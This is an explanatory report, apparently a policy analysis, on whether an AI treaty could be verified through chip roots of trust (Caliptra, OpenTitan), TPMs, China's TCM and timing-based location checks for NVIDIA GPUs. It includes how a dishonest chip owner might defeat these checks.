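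Work on version 2.2 is under way. A conference programme from CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists talks on loading firmware over USB and on more thorough testing of the circuits. Another talk, by engineers from Google and AMD, covers a standard way for data-centre operators and their tenants to install their own identity certificates on a device, independently of the manufacturer's. The organisers expect Caliptra to adopt this method. A verifier might use it to issue its own certificates to chips it has inspected.

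### Who controls the project

Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud business, announced Caliptra with a colleague at an industry summit in 2022. The first release, version 0.5, contained only specifications. That December, the project joined CHIPS Alliance (2022), an open-hardware consortium under the Linux Foundation.

Anyone can attend the meetings, and anyone who signs a standard agreement can contribute code, but the four founders make the decisions. According to CHIPS Alliance's slide presentation *Caliptra*, they form a committee that settles major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so any three can outvote the fourth. The committee also decides who may use the Caliptra trademark.

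All four companies are American, which would probably concern a Chinese verifier. The licence reduces this problem because a Chinese chipmaker could copy the design and manufacture its own version without permission, though it might have to use a different name. American experts would then need to review the chipmaker's changes.

### Audits

The security firm NCC Group examined version 0.9 in August and September 2023, at Microsoft's request. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) lists the ROM, the first firmware that the ROM starts, and the main firmware in its scope, but not the circuit design. The reviewers looked for ways to bypass the firmware checks, drop measurements without leaving a trace, or obtain the chip's secret from side effects such as timing. They also assessed the protections against fault injection.

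They found 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team fixed before the report came out. That number is not alarming for code that had not yet reached version 1.0. Flaws in the ROM are the most important to catch at this stage because nobody can correct them after a chip is made.

The review was part of a security programme run by the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs. According to the slides from CHIPS Alliance, audits under the programme have since covered the circuit design as well as the ROM and firmware. Bryankel (2025) writes for Microsoft in *Caliptra 2.1* that outside firms also carry out formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a circuit has certain properties. The project publishes its tests and their results so that others can repeat the tests. In a May press release, Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells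 security checks for chip designs, refers to a further analysis of Caliptra.

A rival state could repeat any of this work with its own experts. But the audits apply to the published design, and a verifier would still have to confirm that a particular chip implements that design.

### Which accelerators contain Caliptra

The evidence that any specific AI accelerator ships with Caliptra is thin. Based on conversations with engineers, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis forecast early on in *Caliptra* that Microsoft and Google would require it in all the computing, networking and storage-controller chips they buy for their data centres. The specification describes Caliptra as a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips, which means the companies planned to include it but doesn't confirm that they did.

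Later statements are vague about which products use Caliptra. Google (2024) lists it as a component of its security hardware and mentions CPUs, GPUs and TPUs (Google's own AI accelerators) as the kinds of chip it serves, but names no model. Bryankel refers to "broad adoption" without naming a product.

Several accelerators have a root of trust that may or may not be Caliptra. Google (2025) lists an "integrated root-of-trust" as a feature of Ironwood, a recent TPU. AMD's MI455X GPU has a silicon root of trust, according to Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia’s Rubin directly*. Neither description identifies the design. NVIDIA is a founder of Caliptra, but the H100's internal root of trust is NVIDIA's own Foundation Security Processor. Axiado does advertise a product with Caliptra, but it is a security processor for servers and networks, not an AI accelerator.

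Some accelerators may well contain Caliptra without public disclosure, since chipmakers often say little about their security hardware. A treaty negotiator would have to ask them. No update can add Caliptra to a chip built without it, so it can save a hurried program time only on chips whose designers chose it years earlier.

### Why public source code is not enough

Because Caliptra's source code is public, both sides of a treaty can study the design before negotiations begin, without anyone's permission. A verifier can also compile the published firmware and calculate the reference values itself, whereas with an NVIDIA GPU it has to get them from NVIDIA. This requires that compiling the same code always gives the same result.

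Inspectors cannot tell from Caliptra's source code whether the circuits in a finished chip match it. A manufacturer could add a hidden function to its copy of Caliptra without disclosing it. In *Part II* of a series on hardware guarantees for AI, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest comparing an open design with physical scans of randomly selected chips.

Even a perfect copy of Caliptra might sign the hash of firmware that the chip isn't running. Suppose a chipmaker that is helping the prover puts an exact copy in an accelerator and uses it in passive mode. The accelerator's own boot code loads secret firmware but sends Caliptra the hash of the agreed firmware, which Caliptra stores and signs. The certificate is genuine, the nonce is fresh and the measurement matches the reference value, so the verifier accepts the report. Inspecting Caliptra under a microscope would not reveal the deception,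 because Caliptra is working as designed and the false hash comes from another part of the chip.

Subsystem mode makes this harder because Caliptra checks the firmware itself instead of receiving a hash. But the chipmaker still designs the connections between Caliptra and the rest of the chip. It could include another processor that loads its firmware by a different route, or a switch that disconnects Caliptra's controls after start-up. Caliptra also depends on the rest of the chip to indicate whether debugging is on. To rule out these possibilities, a verifier would have to examine how the whole accelerator starts up and what can control it, which would expose some of the chipmaker's most valuable secrets.

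The factory is another weak point. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that version 1.0 does not by itself stop someone in the supply chain from submitting their own key for certification instead of the chip's key. Version 2.0 protects the certification request against tampering, but this does not help against a dishonest manufacturer, which controls the signing key.

### A separate processor beside the accelerator

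Petrie and Aarne propose a way to rely less on the accelerator's maker. Their approach, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would add a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors the accelerator and checks whether its work follows agreed rules. A secure enclosure around both would reveal or respond to physical tampering. The guarantee processor could be much smaller and simpler than the accelerator, and its makers could publish its design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets.

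An open-source root of trust would be a natural starting point for such a processor. Besides Caliptra, the main candidate is OpenTitan. Google and other partners have developed it for seven years, and lowRISC, a British non-profit, maintains it. The first OpenTitan product is a separate chip, whereas Caliptra is a block inside another chip. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports that the chip, made by Nuvoton, now ships in Chromebooks and that Google expected to start using it in data centres later in 2026. Users can buy OpenTitan chips or have their own made from the public design. Two rival states could therefore each manufacture their own, which may be easier to accept than a chip from the other side.

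Neither Caliptra nor OpenTitan could do all of the guarantee processor's work. Petrie and Aarne would like that processor to be able to spot-check an NVIDIA Blackwell chip by repeating the work of one of its 192 main computing units. Caliptra and OpenTitan contain small processors for security tasks, and Caliptra's specification explicitly excludes handling data at high speed. Either design could hold the guarantee processor's keys and check its firmware, while a faster processor did the monitoring.

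A guarantee processor could observe the accelerator by reading its memory from a spare expansion slot, replacing the module that manages the server, or measuring electricity use. These methods avoid passive mode's reliance on hashes that the accelerator supplies, but an attacker might still feed the processor false data. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker could fake memory readings that pass through several components before reaching the expansion slot. NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocks other companies' devices from reading GPU memory directly, so NVIDIA might have to change that mode.

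Their stronger design, which they call an interlock, places the guarantee processor on a path that the accelerator's data must take. The processor can then check the data entering and leaving the accelerator without relying on the accelerator's own reports. The network card is a convenient place for the processor because it carries traffic between servers and data-centre owners can replace it. Amazon already uses its own network cards with NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks.

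A decoy is much less useful against an interlock, because an accelerator that avoids the guarantee processor also loses its connection to the other servers. However, traffic between GPUs over NVLink would not pass through the network card, so 72 GPUs on one NVLink network can do a good deal of computing before anything reaches the card. The interlock would work best for very large training runs that need many racks.

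Someone still has to trust the guarantee processor itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same instructions on three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority answer. Each state could then choose a manufacturer, though a compromised processor might be able to disrupt the other side's computing. Another option is to use FPGAs, chips whose logic can be configured after manufacture. Their uniform structure makes them easier to inspect, and the configuration can be public.

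A guarantee processor gives a verifier better evidence than a root of trust built into the accelerator, but adding the processor takes up much of the time that a program would save by using parts already in place.

### When a signature algorithm becomes unsafe

Attestation and secure boot both depend on digital signatures. If someone found a practical way to forge signatures of a certain type, they could produce false reports, certify chips that don't exist, or sign their own firmware without touching the hardware. A root of trust may not be fixable with new software, as a website would be, because the code that checks the first signature is in ROM and the circuits that do the calculations are fixed.

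lowRISC (2026) gives several reasons for using dedicated circuits. They are faster than software, use less energy and keep the private key where software cannot reach it. Post-quantum algorithms, which should withstand attack by a future quantum computer, have larger keys and need more memory and calculation. In Caliptra's case the circuits for them are substantial. A breakdown from Microsoft (2025) gives 521,368 logic gates for the post-quantum unit, nearly twice as many as for the unit that handles older elliptic-curve signatures.

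Since version 2.0, each certificate in Caliptra's identity chain has had two signatures, one using elliptic curves and one using ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard. If a verifier checks both, an attacker would have to break both algorithms to forge a certificate. Caliptra's firmware also carries an elliptic-curve signature and a post-quantum one.

OpenTitan is further behind on post-quantum cryptography. Its current chip uses a post-quantum algorithm called SLH-DSA to check firmware at start-up, but ML-DSA is planned for the next generation. The project's published roadmap lists 2027 as the year the new post-quantum hardware should be mature, though OpenTitan describes the roadmap's dates as proposals.

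The issue became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when two AI companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The Record (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery as new and valid. The companies named no algorithms, so their statement doesn't show whether the weaknesses affect any chip's attestation. They said the newer US post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA, are unaffected.

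If elliptic-curve signatures became unsafe, a verifier could still rely on the ML-DSA signatures from a Caliptra 2.0 chip, as long as the chipmaker had also certified the chip's ML-DSA key. A firmware update might add a second type of signature to a chip that has only one, but the new key's certificate would still depend on signatures made with the old algorithm. An attacker who could forge those signatures could also forge the certificate. The verifier would have to confirm the new key some other way, perhaps by sending inspectors to record it from each chip.

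## Trusted platform modules in AI servers

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security processor that stores keys and start-up measurements for a whole computer. In an AI server, it belongs to the host, the part that contains the CPU and runs the operating system. TPMs are far more widespread than Caliptra, but they are separate from the chips that an AI treaty would regulate.

TPMs mainly support measured boot. Code on the host sends the TPM a hash of each piece of start-up software, and the TPM can later produce a quote, which is a signed statement of what it has stored.

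### Discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs

A discrete TPM is a chip physically isolated from the main processor, which makes its keys harder for malicious software to reach, according to *Discrete TPM drivers*, a documentation page for an open-source firmware project. A firmware TPM performs the same functions as a program inside the CPU's trusted execution environment. 3mdeb's *fTPM vs dTPM* (2021) explains that a firmware TPM takes up no space on the motherboard and costs much less than a discrete one. A virtual TPM is software that gives a virtual machine its own TPM.

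Each kind of TPM requires a verifier to trust a different party. A discrete TPM requires trust in the maker of a small chip, and a firmware TPM requires trust in the maker of the CPU. A virtual TPM usually depends on the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. Under a treaty, the prover would control the hypervisor. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) warns that a compromised host can undermine a virtual TPM. Newer designs run the virtual TPM inside a confidential virtual machine, but this alone does not establish what software the host is running.

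A discrete TPM suits a treaty best because an inspector can find it on the motherboard and take samples away for examination. It can still be attacked, however. Between them, the TPM-FAIL and faulTPM attacks have extracted secrets from both discrete and firmware TPMs.

### Registers, keys and quotes

A TPM has between 8 and 24 platform configuration registers, each large enough to hold one hash. Software cannot write a chosen value into a register during start-up. It can only extend the register, which works in the same way as Caliptra's cumulative registers:

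new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Suppose a register starts at zero and the host measures a boot loader (hash *a*) and then a kernel (hash *b*). The register first becomes H(0 ‖ *a*) and then H(H(0 ‖ *a*) ‖ *b*), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means "joined to". Measuring the kernel first would give a different final value.

The values in the TPM's registers last until the computer restarts. The Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) requires the TPM and the host's CPU to reset together, so that an owner cannot clear the registers while the host keeps running. TPM 2.0 quotes include a count of restarts, which can help a verifier tell whether the computer restarted between two quotes.

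The manufacturer gives each TPM a unique endorsement key and a certificate for its public half, but the TPM signs quotes with a separate attestation key. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, explains the reason for having two keys. A general-purpose identity key has to sign whatever a questioner sends, so malicious software could use it to sign a forged quote. A restricted attestation key prevents this by signing only quotes that the TPM itself produced.

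The verifier requests a quote through the usual attestation exchange. It sends a nonce along with the list of registers it wants, and the host returns the signed quote and a log of every measurement. The verifier then replays the log, as it would for Caliptra, and compares the entries with reference values.

By convention, each register covers a different part of the start-up process:

| Register | Usual contents |
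|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The motherboard's firmware and its settings |
| 2 and 3 | Start-up code and settings for add-in devices |
| 4 and 5 | The boot loader and its settings |
| 7 | The secure boot policy |
| 8 and 9 | Measurements by the boot loader |
| 10 | Measurements by the operating system |

Register 10 could fill a gap in NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which does not cover the driver. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can hash programs and drivers as the system loads them. It works without a confidential virtual machine, so a verifier might be able to use it on large training clusters where confidential mode is impractical. The evidence is weaker, though, because an administrator could interfere with a program after Linux has hashed it, and Fedorkow and colleagues exclude continuous checks on running software from their scope. The order of events also varies between starts, so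 the verifier has to examine each log entry, and there may be thousands.

All of this depends on the first measurement being accurate. The code that makes it is usually stored in flash memory on the motherboard, and Fedorkow and colleagues stress that neither the TPM nor its supplier can guarantee that code. A motherboard maker that was helping the prover could therefore send the TPM false hashes, as a chipmaker could with Caliptra in passive mode.

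### What is already in place

The international standard ISO/IEC 11889 defines the TPM, which gives two rival states a common specification that neither wrote alone. The standard, *Trusted Platform Module Library*, offers some guidance about the surrounding computer but sets requirements only for the TPM.

Many AI servers already have a trusted platform module (TPM). NVIDIA's *Managing Self-Encrypting Drives* lists a TPM 2.0 in the company's DGX servers from the A100 generation to the B300. Some of NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches, which connect servers in a training cluster, also record their start-up in a TPM. On HPE servers, the TPM is a module that owners can install.

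A server may have a TPM that is not in use. On the DGX B300, the TPM is off by default, according to NVIDIA's *Updating the TPM Firmware*. The owner can turn it on from the server's set-up menu or remotely through the server's management system. A data centre could probably do this for thousands of servers in days or weeks, depending mostly on when it could restart them. The TPMs would still have no record of what those servers had run before the change.

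At least two European companies make certified TPMs. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified Infineon's (Infosecurity Magazine, *German Federal Government Certifies Infineon TPM*). STMicroelectronics updated the document that defines the security claims for one of its TPMs in May 2026 (Collart, *Trusted Platform Module ST33TPHF2XSPI ST33TPHF2XI2C Security Target*). A treaty between the United States and China could therefore use a TPM from a third country, though China might not regard a European supplier as neutral.

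The certificates come from Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating security products. The Trusted Computing Group also has its own certification, which requires a Common Criteria certificate and a set of functional tests. Members run the tests themselves and the group checks the results, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client TPM Certification*. A rival state would probably want to repeat the tests on chips it picked at random.

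If today's signature algorithms are broken, attackers may be able to forge attestations from installed TPMs. The Trusted Computing Group published its first TPM specification with post-quantum algorithms in March 2026 (*New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks*). The specification allows attestation keys to use ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard that Caliptra adopted in version 2.0. TPMs built to earlier versions sign with older algorithms, so a verification program that relied on them would be exposed to this risk.

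### A valid quote from a server without GPUs

Suppose a verifier has registered a server with eight H100s. The verifier sends the server a nonce and asks for registers 0, 4 and 8, which cover the motherboard's firmware, the boot loader and what the boot loader measured. The signature is valid and every log entry matches a reference value.

The prover then switches off the server, moves all eight GPUs to an undeclared building, and restarts the server without them. The firmware, boot loader and operating system have not changed, so the three registers return to the same values and the next quote is as valid as the first. Meanwhile, the GPUs can run in another server that the verifier does not know about.

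The verifier could also ask for register 2. If the computer runs a small program stored on an add-in card when it starts, the host's firmware records the program's hash in this register (TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*). TianoCore, which develops open-source firmware, also advises manufacturers to record the firmware of devices that support SPDM, a standard protocol for requesting a device's measurements. If the host's firmware does this for GPUs, removing them all should change the register's value.

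A prover might be able to swap a registered GPU for an unregistered one without changing the TPM's quote. TianoCore's *Checklist for Platform Developers* tells manufacturers not to record serial numbers or anything else that could identify an individual system. This is sensible for privacy and makes reference values easier to publish, but it means that two H100s with the same firmware and settings would give the same measurements.

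The TPM is only loosely tied even to the host. The Trusted Computing Group's specification pairs each TPM with one motherboard but lets the manufacturer choose how to attach it, for instance by soldering or by cryptographic means. NVIDIA's *Trusted Platform Module Replacement* shows that technicians can replace the TPM in a DGX B200. A verifier that recognises a TPM's key has identified a small removable component, which might no longer be in the server where an inspector first saw it.

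Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, pointed out that a TPM can provide evidence about a computer's software, but that users had no standard way to establish trust in the TPM of a particular machine. Every straightforward method was vulnerable to what Parno called a cuckoo attack, in which the user ends up trusting a different TPM from the one in the machine. Parno found no fully satisfying solution and left the question open.

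Current guidance relies partly on physical security. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that if a thief moves a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device, a verifier may be unable to tell the counterfeit from a real device. They advise the owner to protect the device physically, but under a treaty the owner is the party most likely to move the TPM.

### Tying the GPUs to the host

The cheapest improvement would be to include the GPUs' attestations in the host's report. The host could hash the signed reports from all eight GPUs and extend a TPM register with the result, so that one TPM quote would cover the server and its GPUs. This would take new host software but no new chips. It would also need either servers that run in confidential mode or GPUs that can attest outside it, which NVIDIA does not yet offer.

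A combined report can still be misleading if the host obtained one of the GPU reports from another building. Confidential mode makes this harder because the CPU and GPU set up an encrypted connection. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a Blackwell GPU releases the keys for that connection only after its attestation succeeds. The verifier then has evidence that a specific protected virtual machine can communicate with a specific GPU.

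Intel sells a service whose "composite" attestation covers a confidential virtual machine and up to eight GPUs in one signed result (Intel, 2026). The host's evidence comes from the CPU's confidential-computing hardware, not from a TPM. According to Intel's documentation, a GPU can be in a local or a remote server, so the result does not show that the virtual machine and the GPUs are in the same server.

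Rezabek and colleagues built a system that links a confidential virtual machine to a TPM, meant to catch an operator who combines genuine reports from different machines. Software inside the virtual machine collects the CPU's report and a TPM quote, and the verifier checks that their measurements of the same software agree. The team tested the system on Google Cloud servers with Intel CPUs. AMD's reports currently lack the running measurements the system needs. The system does not cover GPUs, but a verifier might combine it with confidential mode to link the TPM to the CPU and the CPU to the GPU.

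The system's main assumption, that the cloud provider can be trusted, does not suit a treaty. Rezabek and colleagues treat the provider as a neutral third party that certifies its own TPMs and will not tamper with its own machines, because a scandal would harm it more than tampering could benefit it. A prover that is hiding a training run has a much stronger motive to cheat, and may own the data centre or control the company that does.

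The verifier's inspectors could take over the provider's role. Fedorkow and colleagues note that owners who distrust the manufacturer's certificates can inspect a device in a secure place and install their own certificates. Inspectors might do the same for each server and record the TPM's key alongside the identifiers of the GPUs they find inside.

They would then need a way to keep those parts together. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) surveys options including tamper-proof server enclosures, cameras, and checks on the custody of randomly chosen chips. Tamper-proofing still has major technical problems, and tracking millions of chips would be a large logistical task. A seal that only showed whether someone had opened the server would be easier to make. But GPUs and other parts fail, so technicians would regularly have to break the seals,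 and someone the verifier trusted would have to put on new ones.

Random inspection needs relatively few people because inspectors only have to open a small sample of servers. If a prover had removed GPUs from 5% of its servers, inspectors who opened 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the affected servers. This assumes that the prover could not put the GPUs back before the inspectors arrived, so inspectors would need quick access.

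If inspectors and seals establish which GPUs are in a server, the TPM does not reduce that work. It can provide evidence about the host's software between visits, and requesting TPM quotes at random times would be much cheaper than adding visits.

### China's Trusted Cryptography Module

China has had its own alternative to the TPM for almost two decades. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports that security concerns about the foreign TPM technology led China to set up a working group in 2006 to develop a system based on Chinese intellectual property. In December 2007 China issued a specification for the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). The current version is a national standard, GB/T 29829-2022.

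A TCM does much the same job as a TPM. The Chinese standard *GM/T 0012-2020* (2020) defines it as a hardware module that provides cryptographic functions and protected storage for a computer. The main difference is who controls the design and the algorithms. China's trusted-computing standards use Chinese algorithms, such as SM2 for signatures. The technical gap is fairly small, since TianoCore's firmware can already record TPM measurements with SM3, a Chinese hash function.

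For years China also kept foreign TPMs out by law. From 2007 its encryption regulator classed TPMs as core encryption products, which foreign companies could not make or sell there, according to a trade-restrictions database from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank. *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), a conference talk in Washington, describes the same policy, under which only products certified by the regulator could be sold or used in China, and lists TPM chips as an example of the products covered. Software and firmware were exempt, which may have left room for firmware TPMs.

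China loosened its rules on 1 January 2020, when its Encryption Law replaced compulsory approval of commercial encryption products with voluntary certification (Inside Privacy, *China Issued the Commercial Encryption Product Certification Catalogue*). Some imports still need a licence. China's December 2020 list of these includes encrypted phones, encrypted fax machines, dedicated encryption machines and encrypted networking hardware, but not TPMs (*China Publishes Lists and Rules Related to Import and Export*). Unless China adds further restrictions, foreign-owned companies can generally make, sell and import other commercial encryption products without a licence (Steptoe, *The New Chinese Encryption Regime*).

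The preference for a Chinese module remains. Early drafts of a standard for office equipment such as printers and scanners would have made the TCM compulsory. Foreign manufacturers objected in 2023 that replacing TPMs would cost too much, and the final version, published on 29 September 2024, made the TCM optional. The choice of a root of trust for servers that train frontier AI models would probably cause a larger dispute, as the argument over NVIDIA's H20 chips suggests.

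China would prefer a Chinese module in its own servers, because a foreign one might contain a backdoor, but an American verifier would have little reason to trust a quote from a module that Chinese industry had designed and certified. American servers would raise the same problem in reverse. One possible compromise is to fit each server with a module from each country and have both sign the same measurements. However, the Trusted Computing Group's specification provides for only one TPM per computer, so this would require new motherboards or an add-on device, and a hurried program would lose much of the advantage of using existing hardware.

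## Proving location: timed signals to NVIDIA GPUs

A prover can forward an attestation request to a chip in another building or country, but forwarding takes time. By timing the reply, the verifier can calculate the greatest possible distance between the chip and the computer that sent the request. This method is called ping-based location verification (a ping is a short message sent to get an immediate reply). Its supporters mostly want to use it to catch smugglers, for example when chips sold to a company in Malaysia end up in China.

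*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares timing with other ways to locate a chip. GPS can be accurate to a few metres, but its signals often can't reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have built equipment to fake them for about $200. Methods that rely on nearby wifi networks, phone masts or internet addresses are also easy to fool. Timing is much less precise than GPS, with errors of roughly 10 to 1,000 km. Its advantage is that a cheat can't make a signal travel faster than light.

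### How a timed reply limits distance

The verifier needs at least one landmark, a server whose location it knows. A single measurement has five steps:

1. The landmark sends the GPU a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The GPU signs the nonce with its attestation key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives.
4. The landmark checks the signature against the GPU's certificate, to confirm which chip replied.
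5. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The nonce prevents the owner from replying with a signed answer stored on a computer next to the landmark. The GPU doesn't need an accurate clock because the landmark does all the timing.

The measured time covers the journey in both directions, so the formula divides by two:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

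Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore sends a signal to a GPU and receives the reply 6 milliseconds later. The GPU can be at most 200 × 6 ÷ 2 = 600 km away. If the signal might have travelled by radio or laser, the verifier should use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which gives 900 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so both limits rule it out. A reply from Hainan would take at least 20 milliseconds through fibre, and at least 13 by any means.

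Each landmark gives a circle on the map, and the GPU must be where all the circles overlap. A later, unsigned paper, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors. It recommends taking about 20 measurements from each landmark and using the shortest. Internet congestion can only lengthen a reply, so the shortest time gives the tightest limit on the GPU's distance.

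The round-trip time includes the time the GPU spends signing, so each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the circle's radius at fibre speed. A verifier could subtract the shortest time in which a genuine GPU can sign, but it would have to measure this for each GPU model.

Most GPUs also cannot run the exchange by themselves, so the server's CPU handles the connection. The unsigned paper specifies that the CPU should only pass on messages that the GPU has signed. If the GPU signed only the first message and the CPU then answered all the timed pings, an owner could leave the CPU in Singapore and move the GPU to Hainan. Products that combine the CPU and GPU in one unit make them harder to separate.

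### Fibre speed or light speed

The choice of speed affects honest owners as well as cheats. Brass and Aarne worked through two hypothetical cases using real ping times to a landmark in Osaka. In the first, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and in the second, it resells the chip to a restricted buyer in Shanghai. The table doubles their one-way times to give round trips and adds the results at light speed.

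| Chip's location | Landmark | Round trip | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown (the earlier example) | Singapore | 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km |
| Tokyo | Osaka | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | Osaka | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

If the verifier assumes signals travel at fibre speed, the circle for the Tokyo chip stops short of China, and the verifier can clear the chip's honest owner. If it assumes light speed, the circle just reaches Shanghai, about 1,370 km from Osaka, and the owner remains under suspicion. After some experiments with real landmarks, Brass and Aarne thought a light-speed limit might fail to clear honest owners' chips more than half the time.

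The result for the Shanghai chip shows only that it is within 4,848 km of Osaka. That area includes Tokyo, so the result doesn't prove that the chip is in China. A timed reply can show that a chip is close to a landmark but not that it is far away, so a slow reply only gives investigators a reason to look further.

Replies are slower than the physical limit mainly because internet traffic seldom takes a direct route. Moscow and New York are about 7,500 km apart, but Brass and Aarne traced a message between them that travelled 11,050 km. To allow for this, landmarks can ping one another over known distances to measure the normal delay in their region. The unsigned paper suggests setting, for each delay, a maximum distance that would hold for about 95% of those measurements.

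Calibration makes the circles smaller. The unsigned paper cites research that located computers to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe in one study and 450 in the United States in another. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), researchers at Georgetown University put the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Either level of accuracy is usually enough to tell countries apart but too coarse to identify a building.

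### How an owner might cheat

An owner can easily slow a chip's replies by holding them back or sending them on a detour. Suppose the owner of the GPU near Singapore delays its reply from 6 milliseconds to 30. At fibre speed, the circle grows from 600 km to 3,000 km. It still contains the GPU, but it now also contains Hainan, so the verifier can no longer rule Hainan out. Delay doesn't help a smuggler whose GPU is in Hainan, because it enlarges a circle that is already too large. So the verifier should set a deadline and treat any chip that misses it as unverified.

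Adding delay helps an attacker more when the system estimates the chip's actual position. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 study in which added delays moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A system that calculates only a maximum distance avoids this problem, but near a border that distance may not show which country the chip is in. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Gdansk in 1 millisecond could be in either city.

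Making replies faster takes more effort. An owner could lease dark fibre, which is unused cable, as a private line that avoids congestion on the public internet. Brass and Aarne estimate that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Dark fibre can defeat a calibrated limit, because the calibration assumes an ordinary internet connection, but not the fibre-speed limit, which assumes a perfectly straight cable with no delays. The owner would need a radio or laser link to beat the fibre-speed limit, and no link can beat the light-speed limit.

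All of these limits depend on the signing key staying inside the GPU. An owner who extracted the key could copy it to a computer beside the Singapore landmark. That computer would sign each nonce and reply almost immediately, while the GPU worked in Hainan. The timing would be accurate and the signature valid, so the verifier would have no reason to suspect that the GPU was elsewhere. Physical attacks have already exposed attestation keys in some servers, which makes key extraction the most serious weakness for a verifier facing a state.

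### NVIDIA's fleet software

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, estimates location partly in this way. It lets customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres, and NVIDIA told Reuters that it could indicate which country a chip was in. Reuters reported at the time that the location feature would use the GPUs' confidential-computing functions and would come first to Blackwell, while NVIDIA considered options for Hopper and Ampere. The method does not need a Blackwell chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration on H100s, with ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks.

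Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. The tool combines signal delay with telemetry, the data that a server reports about itself. Under a treaty, the telemetry deserves less trust than the signal delay because the prover controls the server that produces it.

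NVIDIA introduced the software as opt-in, and for many owners it still is. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require the software for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States, to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date. In Southeast Asia, cloud providers reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to become official NVIDIA partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

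Before that announcement, NVIDIA had avoided saying whether the software could prevent smuggling. In an interview published by MIT Technology Review on 12 November, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who supports a law on chip tracking, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately agreed that the company could meet the law's requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes Foster's version of their reaction, "yeah, of course we can do this." NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this, and Foster said the company had never put it in writing.

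The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, was more doubtful in public. In March 2026 it called the law's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). "Infeasible" is hard to defend now that NVIDIA plans to make some customers use its own software for the same purpose. Foster's account alone would be weak evidence against the claim, since it comes from one politician who wants the law to pass. "Untested" is a fairer complaint, because a demonstration with willing owners doesn't show how the method performs against an owner trying to defeat it.

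### The Chip Security Act

Foster supports the Chip Security Act, which would require American officials to make sure that exported AI chips can be checked for diversion. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025. By July 2026, lawmakers were moving to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, over Beijing's objections (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

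The Act is close to passing but is not yet law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve attaching them to the defence bill, and that leaders of both chambers had already agreed. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, so the details may differ from earlier versions.

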